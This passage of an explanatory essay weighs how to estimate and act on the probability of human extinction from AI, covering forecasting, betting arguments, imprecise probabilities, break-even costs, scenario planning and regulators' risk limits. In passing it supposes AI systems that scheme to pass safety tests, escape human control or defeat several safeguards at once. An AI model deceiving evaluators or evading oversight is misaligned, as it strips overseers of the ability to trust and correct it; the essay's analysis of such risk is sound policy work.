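A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus made a similar reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the site's forecasts of whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The estimated probability rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. On February 9, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on February 24. A reader following the forecasts would have been better prepared than one following the articles, even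 though forecasters could have argued indefinitely about the right reference class. But troop movements gave those forecasters good evidence every week, and the question was settled within three months.

The manager also argued that giving numbers shows where people disagree. He imagined a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given the attack an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%. The sceptic's numbers contradict each other, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies an initial estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic gave. This helps the manager's case, since nobody would have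 noticed the contradiction if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" throughout.

### A bettor in another world

Nobody would survive to collect on a bet that AI will cause human extinction. In the May 2026 forum debate about counting AI goals, one participant avoided this problem with a thought experiment. He imagined a person in a separate reality that our AI can't affect, who will eventually learn how our world turned out. Someone offers this person a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone in our world and costs one cent if it does. He argued that refusing would be absurd, and that anyone who accepts has an implied probability.

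The bet is so generous that accepting it shows only that the bettor puts our chance of survival above about one in 100 billion. Even the people at MIRI who put extinction above 90% would take it. To learn more, we would have to vary the price. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if our world ends in extinction. A bettor might happily buy it for less than $1 or sell it for more than $50, but prefer not to trade in between. The other participant in the debate described himself in roughly this way, as willing to take lopsided bets but reluctant to bet near even odds. His behaviour implies a range of probabilities, and the thought experiment gives no reason why that range must narrow to a single number.

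This bettor can miss a sure profit by refusing to trade. Suppose someone offers to sell them a ticket for $15 and then to buy one for $20. Considered separately, both offers fall in the range where the bettor prefers not to trade. But accepting both would earn $5 whatever happened to us. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar example to argue that credences should be exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some rules for choosing with ranges forbid turning down both offers, and that Elga has acknowledged this. A bettor who considers the offers together can take the $5 without deciding whether the risk is nearer 5% or 40%.

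One could also force the bettor to take one side at every price, and they would then switch sides at some price. Mark Kaplan, another philosopher, objects that a person compelled to name 0.8 may have no reason to choose it. The same bettor might switch at a quite different price on another day.

The thought experiment removes the problem of observation. Because the bettor can collect, prices can be interpreted as usual, and an organiser could apply the Brier score to extinction without rewarding people for saying zero. But the bettor has the same experiments, history and arguments as we do, and so has no better idea what the ticket is worth. One bettor could sincerely price it at ten cents and another at $90. Watching a thousand worlds like ours build superintelligence would settle the matter, but the bet doesn't provide that evidence.

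### Three claims that people run together

When people say that nobody can put a probability on extinction from AI, they may mean that no such probability exists, that it exists but nobody can know it, or that people can state one but can't check it. The arguments support some of these claims much better than others.

People have credences, and betting shows how to at least roughly measure them, so the claim that no probability exists is false of credences. Keynes's argument is that the evidence itself doesn't fix a number, and he may well be right. Popper's argument gives him some support, because a list that includes an undefined "something else" doesn't determine one number. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate scientists can calculate what would happen if nobody tried to limit warming, but AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users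 want is part of making it a good product. The risk "without safety work" is therefore poorly defined. A forecaster can still ask what will happen, including whatever safety work people do.

Knight's argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's points about past cases and theory support the claim that nobody can know the right probability, and the betting argument doesn't refute it. Still, people can know something about the probability without knowing it exactly. The evidence already seems to rule out both 10⁻⁶⁷ and 99.9999%, and new results can show whether an estimate should go up or down.

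The best-supported of these claims is that nobody can check a stated probability of extinction, for the reasons already given about scoring and track records. Alexander and the Metaculus manager say little against it, except that people can check forecasts on nearer questions. A forecast can still deserve trust when nobody can check it. No one alive today could check a forecast that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2500, but an astronomer's calculation would deserve trust because astronomers have tested the theory behind it many times. AI forecasters' numbers are so weak because they can neither check the result nor rely on a tested theory.

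### A range in place of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians think that a person whose evidence is this thin should have an **imprecise probability**, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain and hearing "0.50496847". Nearly everyone would find this answer silly, and Clifton argues that anyone who does already accepts some imprecision, so the only question is how much to accept.

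Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* uses three urns of 100 marbles each to explain the appeal of imprecise probabilities. The first holds 50 black marbles and 50 white ones, so the chance of drawing black is 50%. The second holds black and white marbles in an unknown ratio, and the third holds marbles of unknown colours. For the third urn, treating "black" and "not black" as equally likely gives black a 50% chance, while treating the eleven basic English colour words as equally likely gives it 1/11. On the imprecise view, 50% is right for the first urn, but the evidence doesn't justify an exact number for the other two. Isaac Levi, an early defender of this view, insisted that declining to name a number need not be a sign of confusion and can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

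People often picture such a set as a committee inside one person's head. Each member has an exact credence, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. Someone whose range for extinction is 1% to 50% is sure that extinction is less likely than drawing a card other than an ace from a shuffled deck, but has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule. The table shows what happens to the two ends of the range.

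| Evidence | 1% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as likely if extinction is coming | 50% | 99% |
| 3 times as likely if extinction is coming | 2.9% | 75% |
| 3 times as likely if it is not | 0.34% | 25% |
| 100 times as likely if it is not | 0.01% | 1% |

Evidence moves the whole range, but the odds at the top remain 99 times the odds at the bottom in every row, as they were before the evidence. The range looks narrow only when strong evidence pushes it close to zero or to certainty.

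New evidence can even widen the range. Suppose two members both say 10%, and a new AI takes a safety test. One member thinks that such an AI would pass 80% of the time if people are going to survive and 40% if they aren't. The other worries that a scheming AI would know what testers want to see, and reverses the two figures. If the AI passes, their credences become 5% and 18%. If it fails, they become 25% and 4%. A person who began with exactly 10% now has a wide range whatever the result. Philosophers call this **dilation**, and some consider it a sign that imprecise probabilities are defective. But it seems to describe AI safety fairly, because people do disagree about whether good behaviour in tests is reassuring.

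A more serious objection is that very wide ranges never move, a problem known as **belief inertia**. Suppose someone starts with every probability from 0% to 100%. Evidence that favours extinction by 100 to 1 would raise a probability of one in a million to about one in 10,000. But the range also includes one in a billion, one in a trillion and still smaller values, and no amount of evidence raises them all, so the range stays at 0% to 100%. A person who claims complete ignorance about AI therefore cannot learn about it from evidence.

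The range of 1% to 50% avoids this only because somebody left out the extremes. Vallinder argues that defenders of imprecision can't easily justify leaving them out. They use a set to include every credence that the evidence allows, and when there is little evidence, that means nearly every credence. If they choose a narrower set by personal judgement, they are doing what they criticised other Bayesians for doing with a single number. Bradley also discusses the problem of inertia, but still thinks that some imprecise probabilities meet the demands of rational belief better than exact ones do, including the demand that people be able to learn.

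The ends of the range are also too exact. Someone who finds 10% arbitrary should find 1% and 50% just as arbitrary, since the evidence doesn't rule out 0.9% or 51%. One could make the ends imprecise by using a set of ranges, but that set would have exact ends too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a practical reply. A person calculating the tides has to include the Moon's gravity but can ignore that of Venus, and similarly a model of belief needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. On this view, the 1% and 50% are approximate, and their exact values aren't worth arguing over.

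Most people who give a range also think that some parts of it are more plausible than others, and weighting those parts can reduce the range to a single number. For example, if they give equal weight to 1% and 50% and none to any other value, the weighted average is 25.5%, and anyone who acts on that average is using an exact probability. A forecaster who wants to keep the range has to avoid averaging it.

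## How should decisions be made when the estimates are this uncertain?

An official considering a particular precaution against AI may only need to know whether the risk of extinction is high enough to justify the precaution. That doesn't always require a precise probability.

### The break-even probability

The usual method is to compare **expected values**, which weight each outcome by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $100, so someone who cares only about the average result should pay $50 to remove it but not $150. By the same reasoning, a precaution against extinction is worth taking if

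reduction in risk × loss > cost

The first term is the reduction in risk, not the risk itself. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explained the difference with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction from one would be about zero, but people would still need to deflect them.

If a precaution removes a fraction f of the risk, it pays for itself when the risk is at least

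break-even probability = cost ÷ (f × loss)

Suppose a life is worth $1 million, far less than the roughly $13 million that American agencies use to assess safety rules. The deaths of 8 billion people would then be a loss of $8,000 trillion, not counting future generations. The table applies this figure to three precautions, with invented costs and effects.

| Precaution | Break-even risk | Worth it at 0.1%? | At 1%? | At 10%? | At 50%? |
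|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of research that removes 1% of the risk | 0.0125% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion of inspections that remove 10% of it | 0.125% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A $100 trillion pause that removes half of it | 2.5% | No | No | Yes | Yes |

People anywhere in this range should agree to fund the research. They would disagree about the pause, which costs nearly as much as the world produces in a year, only because some put the risk below 2.5% and others put it above. All three decisions are the same whether the risk is 10% or 50%.

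The effect of a precaution matters as much as the size of the risk and is just as hard to estimate. If the pause removed only 5% of the risk, its break-even probability would rise to 25%. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that pragmatic safety measures would make AI's harms less severe. Even with those measures, they saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm (in that study's milder sense) from several sources, including weapons and cyberattacks.

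Timothy Gowers used a simpler version of the calculation in October 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was giving up mathematical research to found the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers had joined its advisory panel. Gowers wrote that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8.2 billion).

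This figure is the same whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, so people with very different estimates can accept it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.05% can't, because there isn't that much risk to remove. The weakest assumption is that a small institute can have such an effect. Nobody knows whether it can, and Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of achieving the cut would save 8,200 lives in expectation. Gowers joined the panel without knowing how worried he ought to be, which is reasonable for something that requires so little of him.

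Precautions can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths, and the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to offset them.

### Pascal's mugging

The break-even probability falls as the loss grows, and some people think the loss is much larger than 8 billion lives. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If each of those lives is also worth $1 million, the $100 trillion pause breaks even at a risk of 1 in 50 million.

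Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly cost. Bostrom had himself written about a similar problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named **Pascal's mugging**. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune the next day. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

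One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying in the next day, a risk such men don't worry about. Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% for AI would fall below this cut-off, but the AI sceptics' 0.12% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. However, whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on the period over which it is measured. A 10% risk over a century is only about 1 in 350,000 per day, so a person who applied the cut-off to each day separately would ignore the entire risk.

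No cut-off has general support, but the objection clearly doesn't apply at 0.1% or 1%. People buy insurance against less likely events, and safety regulators routinely deal with yearly risks of one in a million. The objection becomes strong somewhere below that, especially when someone has chosen a number such as one in a trillion only because nobody can rule it out. It can also apply to someone who thinks extinction is likely, if they give their own donation a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it and justify donating by counting 10¹⁶ future lives.

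Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a well-founded 1% estimate would be alarming. They write that, with billions of lives at stake, it would imply spending vastly more on prevention and considering measures as drastic as stopping AI development. They object to the 1% because no method supports it. This objection differs from Pascal's mugging and would apply equally to an estimate of 30%.

### Choosing with a range

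Someone with an imprecise probability, a range instead of a single number, can't calculate a single expected value. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed calculating each option's expected value for every probability in the range, then choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Comparing the options' worst outcomes wouldn't help, because everyone might die whichever option people choose.

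Another rule compares **regret**, which is how much an option's expected loss exceeds that of the best option at the same probability. The table applies both rules to a person whose range is 0.1% to 5%, using the earlier examples of the inspections and the pause.

| Option | Expected loss if the risk is 0.1% | Expected loss if it is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $8 trillion | $400 trillion | $100 trillion |
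| Inspections | $8.2 trillion | $361 trillion | $61 trillion |
| Pause | $104 trillion | $300 trillion | $96 trillion |

The pause has the best worst case, at $300 trillion. The inspections have the smallest maximum regret, because they waste little money if the risk is low and still help if it is high.

The worst case here is always at the top of the range, so the first rule means acting as if the highest probability were true. If the top were 2% instead of 5%, the inspections would have the best worst case. If it were 50%, both rules would favour the pause. Someone who adopts a range because no single number seems justified may find that their decision depends almost entirely on the upper limit, which is just as hard to justify.

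Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. He gives the example of a six-sided die with one side that has a star, two that are blank, and three that nobody has seen. The known star justifies a "Belief" of 1/6 that a star will come up. Since only two sides are known to be blank, the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the unseen sides have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

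Lohn converts the two kinds of evidence into a probability with the formula

probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

An expert who says 25% might have a Belief of 25% in catastrophe and be 75% certain that it won't happen. Another expert who says 25% might have a Belief of only 0.1% in catastrophe and be 0.3% certain that it won't happen, with the other 99.6% being ignorance. The Plausibility of a catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. He notes that the answers could lead to more aggressive policy, because many alarming outcomes are plausible when there is a lot of ignorance.

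His questions are good, but the calculations can give strange results, as he acknowledges. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if both assign the rest to ignorance, but about 4% if both assign it to there being no catastrophe. An official would still need a rule for deciding how much to spend on a risk with a low Belief and a high Plausibility.

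### Planning without probabilities

Harford would rather have officials imagine several futures than agree on a number. He retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's book on scenario planning, about a computer company that forecast demand for computing power but not for laptops. Harford writes that the company's planners should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

The British government already plans for AI in this way. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures and explicitly leaves out how likely each is. For the first edition, the office chose five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and described two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. In the mildest of the updated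 scenarios, "Slow Burn", progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, companies neglect safety in a race, and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

A department can test a policy against all five scenarios to see where it fails. A rule that requires a person to approve every important decision by an AI might work well in Slow Burn but fail in Take-Off, when the decisions come too fast. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a similar one-day exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025.

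Scenarios are good for finding weaknesses that a probability would not reveal, but they are less useful for setting budgets. A minister with £1 billion must decide how much of it to spend preparing for the Take-Off scenario, and the decision will reflect some view of how likely that scenario is, even if nobody writes it down.

Another approach is to reduce the damage that many different events could do. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, as national security analysts often do. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is less vulnerable to criminals, hostile governments and rogue AI, so its managers needn't estimate the chance of each.

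### What official bodies do with the numbers

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses the possibility that AI systems could escape human control. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*), and some consider it implausible (ASIS, *2026 International Safety Report*). The report makes no specific policy recommendations (Australia's Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025), but it does give advice on managing risk.

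IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises that advice, which is to layer several kinds of protection because any one of them may fail. If three independent safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous failures, only 0.8% (0.2³) get past all three. If the safeguards tend to miss the same failures, up to 20% could get past. People can check for shared weaknesses without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

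Governments put probabilities on many other dangers. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) rates the likelihood and impact of the most serious risks to the country. Staffordshire Prepared (2026), a local emergency-planning body, sorts likelihoods into five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each boundary is five times the one before, so planners need only a rough estimate. Even these bands are too precise for extinction from AI, because the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 would go in the lowest band and the concerned experts' 20% in the second highest.

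Britain's 2025 register instead treats AI as a "chronic" risk, according to Jarvis (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to a question in Parliament. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks, which develop over the medium to long term. Jarvis adds that the technology department keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes scenarios where people lose control of AI.

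The most prominent official warnings of late 2026 have been in words rather than numbers. On November 30 Britain's AI Security Institute published a letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they "remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham responded by calling for international agreement on four guardrails, including independent checks on developers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets them out without giving a probability. Two days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that he was worried about human extinction (Lynch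 (2026), *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).

Burnham's response shows that a government can act on a warning without a probability estimate. But other governments can't judge from "highly uncertain" whether the danger justifies inspections or a pause. The Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic, so assessment methods may improve.

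### Risks that regulators tolerate

Hickman, the Metaculus product manager who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that policymakers ask what level of risk they would find unacceptable. Regulators of other dangerous technologies have answered this question.

American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of at most one severe core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and use operating records to estimate how often each happens and how often the pumps, valves and operators that should stop the accident would fail. They multiply these estimates along each path to core damage, then add the results. With about 400 reactors in the world, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one such accident every 25 years on average.

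Aviation regulators started from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, so they allowed each a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

When an industry imposes a risk on the public, Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally considers an individual's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between those limits, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

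Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens. Evan Hubinger's 10% over a decade averages about 1% a year, a hundred times the British limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which falls in the middle zone. The risk would count as broadly acceptable only on an estimate below about 0.007% by 2100. These limits are meant for accidents that kill a few people at a time, and regulators are usually stricter about accidents that could kill many.

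The comparison shows how much risk people normally accept, but regulators couldn't enforce a similar limit on superintelligence. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often valves stick, but nobody has failure rates for an AI's goals or a complete list of the ways it could get past its safeguards. Neither a company nor its critics could therefore show whether a system met a limit of one in a million.

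Some safety rules don't depend on such estimates. European regulators forbid aircraft designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A similar rule could require AI developers to show that people would keep control of a system even if any one safeguard failed. Inspectors would still have to work out how the system might defeat several safeguards at once.

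### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development. They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By this standard, a government that bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download has to persuade those who would have benefited that a speculative danger justifies their loss. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

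Aryeh Englander, the reader who questioned the confident claim that restrictions would increase the risk, wrote that the case against restricting AI was as unclear as the case for it. He didn't conclude that governments should restrict it. He also asked whether policies should do more good than harm if the risk is high, as well as if it is low.

He is right about their prediction, and it matters whether a pause would lower or raise the risk. The earlier calculations assumed that a pause would halve it. If a pause might instead increase the risk by half, perhaps by driving research into secret military laboratories, its expected loss at a 5% risk would be $700 trillion, much worse than doing nothing. An estimate of p(doom) doesn't show which effect a pause would have. That requires evidence about how companies and governments respond to restrictions.

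Narayanan and Kapoor could give up the prediction and still argue that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must justify the restriction. But a company that wants to run a nuclear plant has to show that the plant is safe, partly because the people living nearby haven't chosen the risk. Nobody has chosen the risk from superintelligence either, and reasonable people can also reject the belief that this risk is negligible. Reactor companies, however, know what evidence will satisfy the regulator. Requiring AI companies to prove safety when nobody knows how to do so would amount to a ban, which would also need to be justified.

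Some policies can be justified without settling this argument. Britain's latest budget includes £500 million, about £7 per person, for testing advanced AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham said that Britain suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Much of this spending would therefore probably be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were zero, so it seems to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. Englander's standard is harder to meet, because if the risk is 10%, this spending alone would probably leave most of it in place.
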